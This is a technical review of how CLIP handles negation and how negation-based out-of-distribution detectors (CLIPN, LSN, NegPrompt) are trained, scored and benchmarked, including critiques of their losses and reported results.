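All three inequalities hold in the right-hand column. The main text of *Is CLIP ideal?* states two of the requirements differently from the proof, and this example also satisfies those versions. Kang's group also considers concept vectors at right angles to one another. In that case, the reversed vector gives a cat photo a similarity of 0 to both "a dog" and "not a dog". Adding a component that points towards all the other images breaks the tie, and the inequalities can again all hold.

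So the lemma proves less than the paper claims. It shows only that a text encoder cannot both give "not $x$" the widest possible margin and make negated texts more alike than plain ones. The encoder can still represent negation with a smaller margin, and the argument doesn't rule out finding such vectors through training. The paper's results on attributes and spatial relations rest on separate arguments, which this example doesn't address.

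Even the reversed vector would be enough for a detector. To reject a single class, the detector needs a cat photo to match "not a dog" better than "a dog", and a dog photo to match "a dog" better than "not a dog". The inequality that fails compares two negated texts and doesn't involve an image.

The simplified world's concepts are all equally far apart, though, so it leaves out the hard case of a concept close to "dog", such as "wolf". In CLIP, wolf photos resemble dog photos, and a reversed "dog" vector would rank a wolf nearly as low as a dog. Similarity to that vector is the similarity to "dog" with its sign changed, so it adds no information. To tell wolves from dogs better than "a dog" already does, the vector for "not a dog" would have to point in a different direction, for instance towards features that wolves have and dogs lack.

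### Following "no" through the text encoder

Even if the space can represent negation, the text encoder might lose the negation word before it produces its output. In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) tracked the word through the encoder with a method called causal tracing. The encoder processes a caption in 12 layers. Each layer has a vector for every word, and CLIP builds the caption's vector from the last layer's vector at an end marker.

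The test used pairs of sentences from VALSE, such as "There are no giraffes" and "There are some giraffes". The researchers ran the encoder on the plain sentence, but at one layer and one position they swapped in the vector from the negated sentence. They then measured how much of the negation's effect this single swap reproduced:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{change in image similarity after the swap}}{\text{change in image similarity when the whole sentence is negated}}$$

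A value near 1 means that this one vector carries the negation, and a value near 0 means that it carries none of it.

Up to layer 3, almost the entire effect was at the word "no". At layer 4 it moved to the last two positions, the full stop and the end marker. In the middle layers no single position reproduced more than 60% of it, and from layer 8 onwards it was concentrated at the end marker, so the negation does reach the caption's final vector. Only 8% of the encoder's attention heads, which move information between positions, responded noticeably to "no". The strongest was in layer 4 and carried information from "no" to the full stop, which is consistent with the shift at that layer.

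These tracing results come from the 153 of 490 examples that CLIP got right by a clear margin. Quantmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't explain CLIP's errors, because those cases have no correct effect to reproduce. But the attention heads responded to "no" just as strongly when CLIP was wrong, so overlooking the word is an unlikely cause. The size of the object in the photo mattered more. CLIP chose correctly for 85% of the photos in which the object filled at least a tenth of the picture, compared with 69% on the whole test.

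Sammani and colleagues' classifier for negated captions also points to layer 4, where it was at least 99% accurate in all three sizes of CLIP. It was more accurate in the middle layers than in the late ones, so some of the negation signal may fade before the output.

This accuracy is not strong evidence that CLIP understands negation, because the classifier only had to decide whether a caption was negated, not what the negation applied to. Spotting "no" or "without" would be enough, so a classifier that saw only how often each word appears in the caption would probably do very well too. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) uses word counts as a control for colours and spatial relations. On captions that no longer contained the old label, the last layer of CLIP's text encoder beat the word counts for colour but scored only a fifth as high as they did for spatial relations. The encoder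 can therefore lose information that is plain in a caption's words.

CLIP also doesn't necessarily use all the information a classifier can find. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes in a review of such classifiers that they measure whether information is available, not whether it affects the output. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026) found a similar gap in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. CLIP often fails to match attributes to the right objects, as if it saw only a bag of words, even though its vectors contain the information about which attribute belongs to which object.

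### How far "not" moves the vector

Alshehri and colleagues measured the effect of "not" at the encoder's output, using CLIP ViT-B/32 and the object names in COCO. They subtracted the vector for the plain name from the vector for the negated one:

$$\Delta_X = \mathbf{t}(\text{"not } X\text{"}) - \mathbf{t}(\text{"}X\text{"})$$

On average, this shift is 31% as long as the vectors. For vectors of length 1, that corresponds to a cosine of $1 - 0.31^2/2 \approx 0.95$ between "dog" and "not dog". A complete reversal would take a shift of length 2. In a plot of CLIP's text vectors in *Not Just What's There* (2026), "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman" also lie close together, while pairs about other things lie well apart.

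The shift points in a useful direction. Its similarity to an image averaged −0.017 if the image contained the object and +0.008 if it did not. Ranking images by the shift alone put an image without the object above one with it 70% of the time, an AUC of 0.70. So "not" does tend to lower the score of an image that shows the object. But the shift never acts alone, because the full score for an image vector $\mathbf{v}$ is a sum:

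$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}(\text{"not } X\text{"}) = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}(\text{"}X\text{"}) + \mathbf{v}\cdot\Delta_X$$

The word "not" lowers the score of an image that shows the object by about 0.025, relative to one that doesn't, but the object's name usually raises it by more. In Nie's elephant photo, described earlier, the right name added at least 0.05, so the net effect would still favor the elephant. These two numbers come from different experiments, but CLIP's rankings are consistent with them. With the query "no X", CLIP ranked an image with the object above one without it 88.8% of the time, about as often as with "a X" (88%).

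### When a signal is too weak to change the order

A small proof in *Similarity Is Not Logic* makes this more general. It splits the negated text's vector into a part along the plain object's vector and a remainder at right angles to it. The remainder can reverse the order of two images only if it favours the opposite image and does so by a larger amount. Let $G$ be the remainder's share of the variance in scores across images. If both parts vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the share of image pairs that change order is

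$$P = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{1-G}$$

With $G$ at 10%, about 10% of pairs change order. Even with $G$ at 50%, only a quarter do, whereas correct negation would reverse nearly all of them. The formula is approximate because the two parts are moderately correlated in the actual data.

As Alshehri and colleagues then amplified the remainder, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 12% to about 66%. This confirms that the text vector contains a usable signal that is normally too weak to matter.

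The remainder is a fairly weak signal, however. Reversing the ordinary score for the object's name orders 88.7% of pairs correctly, far more than using the remainder at any strength. For the average object, about one random direction in five did as well as the remainder. Its accuracy also depends on the prompt's wording. The remainder alone ordered 65% of pairs correctly for "not a X", 59% for "without a X" and 53% for "no X", which is barely above guessing.

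Much of the remainder is also the same for every object, with an average cosine of 0.65 between the remainders for different objects. Swapping the remainders between objects, so that "cat" received the one for "dog", lowered the share of correct pairs to 51%. The common part seems to mark a text as negated without helping to decide which images to reject, much like the shared component $\mathbf{u}$ in the counterexample above. That part would be enough for a classifier that only has to recognise negated captions, which may be why such a classifier can be almost perfect while CLIP still retrieves the wrong images.

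For "neither A nor B", the remainder gives its highest scores to images that contain both objects and its lowest to images that contain neither, so making it stronger doesn't help. An OOD detector therefore can't simply put its whole class list into one negated prompt.

### Is the similarity score to blame?

*Similarity Is Not Logic* concludes that the encoder represents negation but the similarity score does not reflect it, so fine-tuning the encoder addresses the wrong problem. The paper tested five models with extra training on negation or sentence structure. With the query "no X", they ordered between 9.3% and 19.0% of pairs correctly, hardly better than the original CLIP. This is evidence against the view that CLIP only needs more negated captions.

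But when only one object is negated, the problem is the encoder, not the similarity score. If the encoder mapped "no X" to the opposite of its vector for "X", cosine similarity would order about 88% of pairs correctly, which matches the paper's own remedy of scoring the plain name and applying the negation afterwards. The encoder doesn't produce such a vector. The score does limit combined queries such as "A but not B", because it adds up evidence, so a strong match for A can offset the presence of B. A detector that tests one class at a time avoids most of this problem.

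The most likely cause is CLIP's training, though a shortage of negated captions is only part of the problem. The contrastive loss does little to push "no dog" far from "dog", even when the caption is accurate. Adding more negated captions may not help much if they also describe what is visible. Given the caption "a kitchen with no people", the model can find the right image mostly from the word "kitchen" and largely ignore the rest.

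## How does CLIPN train a text encoder to say "no"?

CLIPN (short for "CLIP saying no"), a detector from Wang and colleagues, changes the training loss as well as the captions. It adds a second text encoder to CLIP and trains it to predict whether a caption or its negation better fits an image, treating each image-caption pair separately.

### A copy of the text encoder

CLIPN uses CLIP's image encoder and text encoder unchanged. The only encoder it trains is the new "no" encoder, which starts as a copy of the text encoder. This makes training faster. With ViT-B/32, one of the versions of CLIP that needs less compute, a training step takes 0.14 seconds, compared with 0.22 for training CLIP itself.

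Wang and colleagues trained CLIPN on CC3M, a collection of about three million web images whose captions use general words such as "person" in place of names. They made ten passes through the data in batches of 2,048, using four RTX 3090 graphics cards. A program generates the negated captions by putting each original caption into a template picked at random from a list that includes "a photo without {caption}" and "a photo not containing {caption}".

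In another version, 16 trained vectors replace the opening words, such as "a photo without", and the caption follows as before. This version, which receives no English negation, gives the best average results.

In both versions, the "no" encoder receives only negated texts. The plain texts go to the other encoder, so the "no" encoder never has to distinguish "a photo without a dog" from "a photo of a dog". It could learn a suitable vector for each caption that follows "without" even if that word had no effect on its output.

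At test time, class names replace the captions. The text vectors for a given class list don't change, so the user computes them once, and the second encoder adds almost no computation per image. Miyai and colleagues count CLIPN as a zero-shot method because it uses no images from the ID dataset, though they note that the extra training makes it less scalable.

### The "no" probability

Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and let $s^{\text{no}}_{ij}$ be the similarity between the same image and the negated caption. The "no" probability is a softmax over just these two:

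$$p^{\text{no}}_{ij} = \frac{e^{s^{\text{no}}_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + e^{s^{\text{no}}_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The "no" probability is above one half when the image is more similar to the negated text than to the original text. Suppose a dog photo has a similarity of 0.33 to "dog" and 0.30 to "no dog". At a temperature of 0.01, its "no" probability is 0.05. For a photo of a brick wall with similarities of 0.18 and 0.21, it is 0.95.

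The first of two losses, the image-text binary-opposite loss, pushes this probability towards 0 for an image's own caption and towards 1 for every other caption in the batch:

$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\left(1-p^{\text{no}}_{ii}\right) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i} \ln p^{\text{no}}_{ij}$$

A batch of 2,048 has 2,048 true pairs and about 4.2 million mismatched ones. The loss averages each group separately, so the two groups carry equal weight. A model that gave every pair the same "no" probability would have a loss of at least $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$, while a perfect model would reach 0.

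CLIP's loss barely rewards understanding "not a photo of a dog", because such a text does little to pick out one image. CLIPN only requires a negated text to fit some images better than its plain counterpart does, and other images worse.

### Captions that are not really absent

The second half of this loss assumes that no other caption in the batch describes the image, which is sometimes wrong. In *FFF*, Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2024) examined batches of 1,000 pairs from CC3M, the same collection, and found that CLIP often ranked other captions above the image's own. Many of those captions were acceptable descriptions. For example, the caption of one racing car photo describes a racing driver steering "during video game subject", while a higher-ranked caption from another image describes a racing driver steering "during event". If both pairs landed in the same CLIPN batch, the loss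 would push the photo towards "a photo without" a racing driver steering a car.

The separate averages limit the damage. Suppose that $k$ other captions in the batch fit an image as well as its own does, and that the model can't tell them apart. The loss is then lowest when

$$\frac{p^{\text{no}}}{1-p^{\text{no}}} = \frac{k}{N-1}$$

With 20 such captions in a batch of 2,048, the "no" probability for a fitting caption settles at about 0.01 instead of the correct 0. Even if the subject were so common that 30% of the other captions fit, the probability would be 0.23, still below 0.5.

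A more serious weakness is that most mismatched pairs are too easy. A random caption from CC3M usually has nothing to do with the image, so a model can get nearly all of these pairs right by predicting "no" whenever the match is poor. Detectors most need help with close mismatches, such as a photo of a wolf with a caption about a dog, but these will be rare.

Training also differs from use, because CLIPN trains on negations of whole captions while a detector negates class names. "A photo without a dog on the grass" correctly describes a photo of a dog on a sofa, so the loss is right to pull the two together, even though the photo shows a dog. The training procedure doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the photo has no dog.

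### What would happen if "no" were an exact opposite

The text semantic-opposite loss, which Wang and colleagues simply add to the first, ignores the images. It pushes each negated caption's vector $\mathbf{g}^{\text{no}}_i$ away from the plain caption's vector $\mathbf{g}_i$:

$$L_2 = 2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert \mathbf{g}_i - \mathbf{g}^{\text{no}}_i \right\rVert$$

All the vectors have length 1, so the distance between two of them is at most 2, and the loss reaches 0 when the vectors in each pair point in opposite directions. The paper's formula also divides the 2 by $N$, which would make the minimum almost −2 and contradicts the paper's text. This error only shifts the loss by a constant, so it doesn't affect training.

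Reaching that minimum would make the "no" encoder useless. If $\mathbf{g}^{\text{no}} = -\mathbf{g}$, an image's similarity to the negated text is $-s$, and the "no" probability becomes

$$p^{\text{no}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2s/\tau}}$$

This depends only on $s$, the similarity CLIP already provides. Ranking images by the "no" probability of their best-matching class would give the same order as ranking them by raw maximum similarity, a method that does worse than MCM. Since CLIP's similarities are usually positive, the "no" probability would almost never exceed one half. The brick wall, with a similarity of 0.18, would get about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ for "no dog".

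Any new information must therefore come from the first loss. To see where it could enter, split the negated vector into a part along the plain one and a remainder $\mathbf{r}$ at right angles to it:

$$\mathbf{g}^{\text{no}} = -a\,\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{r}$$

For an image vector $\mathbf{f}$, the difference that decides the "no" probability is then

$$s^{\text{no}} - s = \mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{r} - (1+a)\,s$$

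Only the term with $\mathbf{r}$ can tell the detector something that $s$ does not. The second loss favours a large $a$, which leaves less room for $\mathbf{r}$:

| $a$ | Distance between the two vectors | Length of $\mathbf{r}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

The two losses conflict near the bottom of the table. If the vectors were exact opposites, a mismatched pair with a similarity of 0.15 would add about 30 to the sum inside the first loss at CLIP's usual temperature, while the second loss can fall by at most 2. So training should settle well before the vectors become exact opposites.

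If $\mathbf{r}$ adds about the same amount $t$ for every image, the "no" probability exceeds one half whenever $s$ is below $t/(1+a)$. The negated text then only sets a threshold on the ordinary similarity. This could still be useful, because a similarity of 0.25 may be high for one class name and low for another, and the threshold can differ between classes. But it has nothing to do with the meaning of "no". To reject a wolf that matches "dog" as well as many dogs do, without also rejecting those dogs, $\mathbf{r}$ would have to add more for wolves than for dogs.

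### Two ways to decide

Wang and colleagues give two rules for deciding from these probabilities whether an image is out-of-distribution. Both rules also use the ordinary softmax probability $p_c$ of each known class $c$.

The *competing-to-win* rule selects the class with the highest probability. It accepts the image if that class's "no" probability is at most one half, without using the other negated texts.

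Wang's group considered this rule too aggressive when the best class is only slightly ahead of the rest. The *agreeing-to-differ* rule therefore uses all the classes and creates an extra, unknown class with the probability

$$p_{\text{unknown}} = 1 - \sum_{c=1}^{K} \left(1-p^{\text{no}}_c\right) p_c$$

The class probabilities add up to 1, so this simplifies to

$$p_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c\, p^{\text{no}}_c$$

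The rule averages the "no" probabilities, weighting each by the probability of its class. It rejects the image if this average is greater than the largest class probability.

Here is an invented case in which the two rules disagree:

| Class | Class probability | "No" probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Cat | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Car | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Unknown | | | 0.54 |

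Competing-to-win uses only the "no" probability for "dog", which is 0.45, and accepts the image. Agreeing-to-differ assigns the unknown class a probability of 0.54, higher than the 0.40 for "dog", so it rejects the image.

However, the second rule, agreeing-to-differ, can be less strict than the first, competing-to-win. In the earlier example, a softmax at a temperature of 0.01 gave the wolf photo a probability of 0.9997 for "dog". Suppose the "no" encoder works well and gives "no dog" a probability of 0.90. Competing-to-win then rejects the wolf, which is the kind of image CLIPN is meant to catch. Agreeing-to-differ accepts it, because the unknown class gets only about 0.90, which is less than 0.9997. When one class has nearly all the probability, agreeing-to-differ can hardly ever reject an image, whatever the "no" encoder produces.

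The benchmark results don't show this weakness. Wang's group calls both rules "threshold-free", but AUROC and FPR95 are computed by comparing scores with thresholds. The score is $1-p^{\text{no}}$ of the best class for the first rule and $1-p_{\text{unknown}}$ for the second. With a suitable threshold on the second score, a detector could still reject the wolf.

### Results on ImageNet

With ImageNet-1K as the known classes and a ViT-B/16 image encoder, Wang and colleagues obtained these averages over three training runs, using learned prompts:

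| OOD collection | Competing-to-win, AUROC | Competing-to-win, FPR95 | Agreeing-to-differ, AUROC | Agreeing-to-differ, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 90.88% | 28.58% | 95.27% | 23.94% |
| SUN | 89.38% | 31.64% | 93.93% | 26.17% |
| Places | 86.85% | 37.55% | 92.28% | 33.45% |
| Textures | 78.28% | 56.59% | 90.93% | 40.83% |
| Average | 86.35% | 38.59% | 93.10% | 31.10% |

Jiang and colleagues reprint the agreeing-to-differ figures with Places and Textures swapped, so the two papers seem to disagree about which collection is harder.

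Agreeing-to-differ beats MCM's average AUROC of 90.77% and average FPR95 of 42.74%, although the two detectors use differently trained versions of CLIP. On Places, both detectors have a lower FPR95 than a flawless detector would, because so many of those images contain known objects.

Competing-to-win has a better FPR95 than MCM but a clearly worse AUROC, so it must do worse at stricter thresholds. It is also the score that depends most directly on a single negated text. Switching to agreeing-to-differ raises the AUROC by almost seven points. This adds both the ordinary class probabilities and the other classes' "no" probabilities to the score, and the results don't separate their effects.

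CLIPN's performance also depends a good deal on the image encoder. With ViT-B/32, the AUROC of agreeing-to-differ falls to 90.53% and its FPR95 rises to 40.07%. Jiang and colleagues found that their own method, NegLabel, was less sensitive to this change.

In two smaller tests, Wang's group drew the known and unknown classes from the same dataset, either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photos in 10 and 100 classes. Compared with an ordinary softmax score, agreeing-to-differ raised the AUROC from 85.58% to 90.08% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.76% to 82.51% on CIFAR-100. At the usual threshold, it still accepted 53.21% of the unknown images on CIFAR-10 and 65.98% on CIFAR-100.

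### Which parts matter

Wang's group also removed or replaced parts of CLIPN and measured the AUROC again. These are averages over the four collections:

| Decision score | Version | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing-to-differ | full method, learned prompts | 93.10% |
| Agreeing-to-differ | handwritten prompts | 91.53% |
| Agreeing-to-differ | learned prompts, first loss only | 91.01% |
| Competing-to-win | learned prompts | 86.35% |
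| Competing-to-win | handwritten prompts | 81.05% |

The second loss adds about two points and improves results on all four collections, even though it supplies no information about images. This gain could occur without the encoder understanding negation any better. One possible reason is that a larger $a$ gives the ordinary similarity more weight in the "no" probability. Another is that the loss separates the two text vectors, which are nearly identical in CLIP.

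Handwritten prompts, the only ones that contain an actual "without" or "not", do worse than learned prompts. They score less than a point above MCM with agreeing-to-differ and almost ten points below it with competing-to-win. They beat learned prompts only on Textures, by 1.22 points with agreeing-to-differ.

A more informative control would train the second encoder on the same captions with a neutral opening, such as "a photo of", in place of the negated one. If the results stayed the same, the word "without" would have contributed nothing. The learned prompts are close to such a test because they contain no English negation, but training could in principle have turned them into vectors that mean "without".

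### How stable the gains are

The code page of xmed-lab, the laboratory behind CLIPN, lists three newer runs with ViT-B/16. They average slightly better than the paper, with an AUROC of 93.45% and an FPR95 of 29.46%, because the code now also averages the learned "no" prompts. But the runs differ noticeably although their settings are the same. For agreeing-to-differ, averaging each run over the four collections gives:

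| Run | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.62% | 32.78% |
| 2 | 94.32% | 26.02% |
| 3 | 93.42% | 29.57% |

The best and worst runs are 1.7 points apart in AUROC, almost as much as the second loss adds. The paper's figures are averages of three runs, so they vary less than single runs, and a gain on all four collections is unlikely to be pure chance. The exception on Textures could easily be chance, since the three runs on that collection range from 89.61% to 92.46%.

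In the conference proceedings abstract, Wang and colleagues also report a smaller lead for CLIPN, at least 1.1 points of AUROC and 7.37 points of FPR95 over seven other methods, compared with 2.34 and 11.64 in the preprint. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) left CLIPN out of their comparison of CLIP-based detectors in *COOkeD* because they "were unable to reproduce the paper's results". They don't describe what went wrong, so the problem may be with the set-up rather than the method.

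### Dogs, cats and "no" cats

Benchmark scores can't show whether the "no" encoder has learned negation, so Wang and colleagues also plotted the similarity of all the dog photos in CIFAR-10 to the texts "dog", "cat", "no dog" and "no cat". Ideally, the photos would match "dog" and "no cat". With the original CLIP, the four sets of similarities lie on top of one another.

For CLIPN, the paper reports that the dog photos have a clearly higher similarity to "dog" and a lower one to "no cat", and presents this as a sign of a strong ability to match images with "no" texts. The description as written doesn't support that conclusion, because the stated ideal is a higher similarity to "no cat". Perhaps the sentence should read "no dog", which would describe the intended result.

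Even the intended pattern would be weak evidence that the text encoder understands "no", because a fixed threshold could produce it. Suppose every "no" text had a similarity of 0.26 to every image. A dog photo with similarities of 0.33 to "dog" and 0.21 to "cat" would then match "dog" better than "no dog", and "no cat" better than "cat", as intended. A stronger test would compare the similarity of "no dog" to photos of dogs with its similarity to photos of wolves that match "dog" equally well.

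Another illustration in the paper uses CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unknown ones. A softmax score wrongly accepted 666, 410 and 171 unknown images at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, while agreeing-to-differ accepted 45. Wang's group attributes the difference to the "no" logic. But the comparison leaves out how many known images each detector rejected, and a detector that rejected every image would wrongly accept none.

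### Limits the paper states

Wang and colleagues say they have not clearly shown that CLIPN extends to segmentation or object detection, where a system must locate the unknown object within the image. They are also unsure whether it works on specialised images, such as medical scans and satellite photos, because it depends on CLIP and researchers have not studied enough how well CLIP handles such images.

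Later results for other detectors suggest that the second concern is justified. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested detectors on satellite photos, treating some land types as known and others as unknown. With ViT-B/16, MCM had an AUROC of 71.85%, while NegLabel had 65.85% despite using thousands of extra nouns. CLIPN compares its negated texts with image vectors from the same kind of frozen encoder, so if those vectors barely differ between two land types, a better "no" encoder can't restore the difference.

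## Can negative prompts be learned without retraining CLIP, and do they mean "not"?

CLIPN trains a whole text encoder on about three million images. Two later detectors, LSN and NegPrompt, leave both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and train only a short sequence of vectors in the prompt. They train on some labelled photos of the known classes and no OOD images. If the known classes are dog, cat and car, whatever these detectors learn about "not a dog" comes only from photos of dogs, cats and cars.

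### How prompt learning works

Prompt learning puts trained vectors in place of words such as "a photo of a". In CoOp, the standard method, the prompt for class $c$ is

$$[\mathbf{v}_1, \mathbf{v}_2, \dots, \mathbf{v}_L, \mathbf{w}_c]$$

where $\mathbf{w}_c$ is the vector for the class name and the $L$ vectors before it, often 16, are usually the same for every class. Training computes CLIP's usual softmax over the classes for each labelled photo and adjusts the vectors to make the correct class more probable. With 512 numbers per vector, a prompt of 16 vectors has 8,192 adjustable numbers. A variant called CoCoOp adds a small network that shifts the vectors slightly for each photo.

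CoOp and CoCoOp use no negative prompts, yet they detect OOD images better than MCM does with a handwritten prompt. Any gain from a negative prompt should therefore be measured against their results.

### LSN's loss

Nie and colleagues motivate LSN ("Learn to Say No") with the example of a classifier for cats and horses. Pointed ears are enough to tell the two apart, so the classifier mistakes a tiger, which has similar ears, for a cat. A prompt trained to match images that are not cats must rely on something that the other classes have and cats lack. This may be a different feature, such as a large body, which tigers share with horses.

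LSN therefore learns separate negative prompts for each class. Let $n_c$ be the similarity between an image and the negative prompt for class $c$. If the image belongs to class $y$, its loss is

$$L_{\text{neg}} = -\ln\frac{e^{(1-n_y)/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{(1-n_c)/\tau}} = -\ln\frac{e^{-n_y/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{-n_c/\tau}}$$

The 1 cancels, leaving an ordinary classification loss with the signs of the similarities reversed. For a dog photo, the negative prompt for "dog" should match worse than the negative prompts for "cat" and "car". Real negation would produce this pattern, since "not a dog" is false of the photo, while "not a cat" and "not a car" are true.

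However, the loss only compares negative prompts with one another. It doesn't require the dog photo to match "dog" better than "not dog", and adding the same amount to all the $n_c$ doesn't change the loss.

Each class gets three negative prompts because there are many ways of not being a dog. A second term, the semantic orthogonality loss, keeps the three from converging on the same feature:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{c}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(\mathbf{t}_{c,i}, \mathbf{t}_{c,j})\right|$$

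Here $\mathbf{t}_{c,i}$ is the text encoder's output for the $i$-th negative prompt of class $c$. The term is smallest when the outputs for a class are at right angles to one another, and it has a weight of 0.1 in the total.

### LSN's score

At test time, LSN subtracts a score for the negative prompts from the MCM score for the learned positive ones:

$$S(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} - \min_c \frac{e^{n_c/5}}{\sum_j e^{n_j/5}}$$

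The second term is small when one negative prompt matches much worse than the rest, as it should for an image of a known class. The temperatures are 1 and 5 because training used 0.01 for the positive prompts and 0.05 for the negative ones. Both are high enough for the same approximation as with MCM:

$$S(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left[(s_{\max}-\bar{s}) + \tfrac{1}{5}(\bar{n}-n_{\min})\right]$$

The first gap is the one that MCM measures. The second is the distance between the average negative prompt and the worst-matching one.

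As with CLIPN, if the negative prompts were exact opposites of the positive ones ($n_c = -s_c$), they would add no information. The second gap would equal the first, so the score would rank images in the same order as MCM. LSN's loss doesn't prevent this, because in that case it would reduce to the ordinary classification loss.

The score also doesn't require both gaps to concern the same class. An image could match "dog" best and the negative prompt for "cat" worst, and the detector would count both as evidence that the image is familiar.

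### What the negative prompts add

Nie and colleagues tested LSN on 100 ImageNet classes, using 128 training photos per class, and on all 1,000 classes, using 64. These are the averages over the four usual OOD collections with ViT-B/16:

| Detector | 100 classes, FPR95 | 100 classes, AUROC | 1,000 classes, FPR95 | 1,000 classes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.58% | 94.48% | 43.55% | 90.62% |
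| CoCoOp, positive prompts only | 14.86% | 97.06% | 38.63% | 91.61% |
| CoCoOp with LSN | 8.56% | 98.05% | 30.22% | 92.96% |
| CLIPN | | | 31.10% | 93.10% |

On 100 classes, LSN's FPR95 is 24 points lower than MCM's. Learned positive prompts account for almost 18 of those points, and negative prompts for a little over 6. On 1,000 classes, the negative prompts lower FPR95 by more than 8 points. The result is about level with CLIPN's, and LSN needs much less training.

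LSN's gain on 100 classes depends on the negative loss. To test whether the gain came simply from having more vectors to train, the researchers learned three positive prompts instead of one and got an FPR95 of 15.21%, no better than before. Removing the orthogonality term raised the FPR95 from 8.56% to 10.73%.

LSN also takes twice as long as CoOp to train and run, and its negative prompts work poorly with few training photos. They improve faster than the positive prompts with more photos, but the benefit of adding photos levels off because there are so few parameters to train.

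### NegPrompt's three losses

NegPrompt, the method in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024), learns two negative templates that all classes share. The user can put any class name at the end of a template, including names that never occurred in training.

CoOp first learns a positive template from 16 photos per class. NegPrompt then freezes that template and uses three losses to train negative templates, which start as copies of it.

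The first, the negative-image separation loss, takes the image's similarities to all the negative prompts. With $p$ templates and $K$ classes there are $M = pK$ of these, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{NIS}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\frac{e^{n_m/\tau}}{\sum_{l=1}^{M} e^{n_l/\tau}}$$

This is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the softmax over the negative prompts.

The second loss, with a weight of 0.1, pulls each negative prompt towards the positive prompt for the same class, so that no negative prompt ends up far from every image, known or unknown. The third loss, with a weight of 0.05, pushes the negative prompts of the same class apart, much like LSN's orthogonality term.

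### Does the first loss push known images away?

Li and colleagues say that the first loss drives the negative prompts away from ID images. The formula doesn't do this directly. Adding the same amount to every $n_m$ leaves the loss unchanged, and its minimum, $\ln M$, occurs whenever all the similarities are equal, whether they are high or low. The gradient shows the same thing:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{NIS}}}{\partial n_m} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(F_m - \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

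Here $F_m$ is the softmax probability of negative prompt $m$. Training lowers the similarities whose probability is above $1/M$ and raises those below it, and these effects add up to zero. The other two losses don't lower the overall level of similarity either. The second probably raises it, because it pulls the negative prompts towards the names of the known classes.

The first loss makes an image's similarities to the negative prompts more equal. The negative prompts start as copies of the positive ones, so a dog photo at first matches the negative prompt for "dog" best. Training lowers the photo's similarity to that prompt and raises its similarity to the other negative prompts.

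This could explain a measurement that the paper offers as evidence for the method, even if the templates don't mean "not". On average, ID images are most similar to a positive prompt, and OOD images to a negative one. An ID image matches one class name much better than the rest, and flattening removes that peak. An OOD image matches the names more evenly, so flattening lowers its highest similarity less.

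### Opposite targets for the same photo

A true negation would not satisfy NegPrompt's first loss. The table shows invented similarities between a dog photo and three negative prompts, and the loss each method assigns to them. The temperature is 0.05 for LSN, the value used in its training, and 0.01 for NegPrompt.

| How the negative prompts behave | "Not dog" | "Not cat" | "Not car" | LSN loss | NegPrompt first loss |
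|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| like a true negation | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 5.69 |
| all equally high | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| all equally low | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| like the plain class names | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 3.88 | 10.00 |

LSN and NegPrompt both call their prompts negative but train them towards different patterns. LSN's loss is lowest for the true negation. NegPrompt's loss is lowest when the photo matches all the negative prompts equally, so it penalises a template that separates the false statement from the two true ones.

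NegPrompt's score fits its loss. It is the MCM score with the negative prompts added to the denominator:

$$S(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau} + \sum_{m} e^{n_m/\tau}}$$

The negative prompts therefore compete with the class names, as the nouns do in NegLabel. If the templates meant "not", a dog photo would match the negative prompts for all 999 other ImageNet classes, and its score would fall. For the detector to work, a dog photo has to match every negative prompt only weakly, including the one for "cat". The templates would therefore have to express something like "outside the known classes" rather than "not a cat".

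### NegPrompt's results

With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, NegPrompt reached an average AUROC of 94.81% and an FPR95 of 23.01%, better than CLIPN on both metrics. It kept CoOp's classification accuracy of 72.1% because the positive template stays frozen.

The paper reports an improvement in FPR95 of about 28 points over CoOp, but this figure is calculated from a misprinted average. CoOp's four results in the same table average 38.9%, not 51.68%, so the improvement is about 16 points. The lead over MCM is also somewhat uncertain, because the MCM figures come from an earlier paper that used OpenAI's version of CLIP, while NegPrompt uses a version trained on the public dataset LAION-2B.

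Removing the second loss raised the FPR95 to 27.06%, and removing the third raised it to 26.53%. In both cases, the detector still performed much better than CoOp. Training in two stages mattered far more, since the FPR95 rose to 90.07% when Li and colleagues trained the positive and negative templates together.

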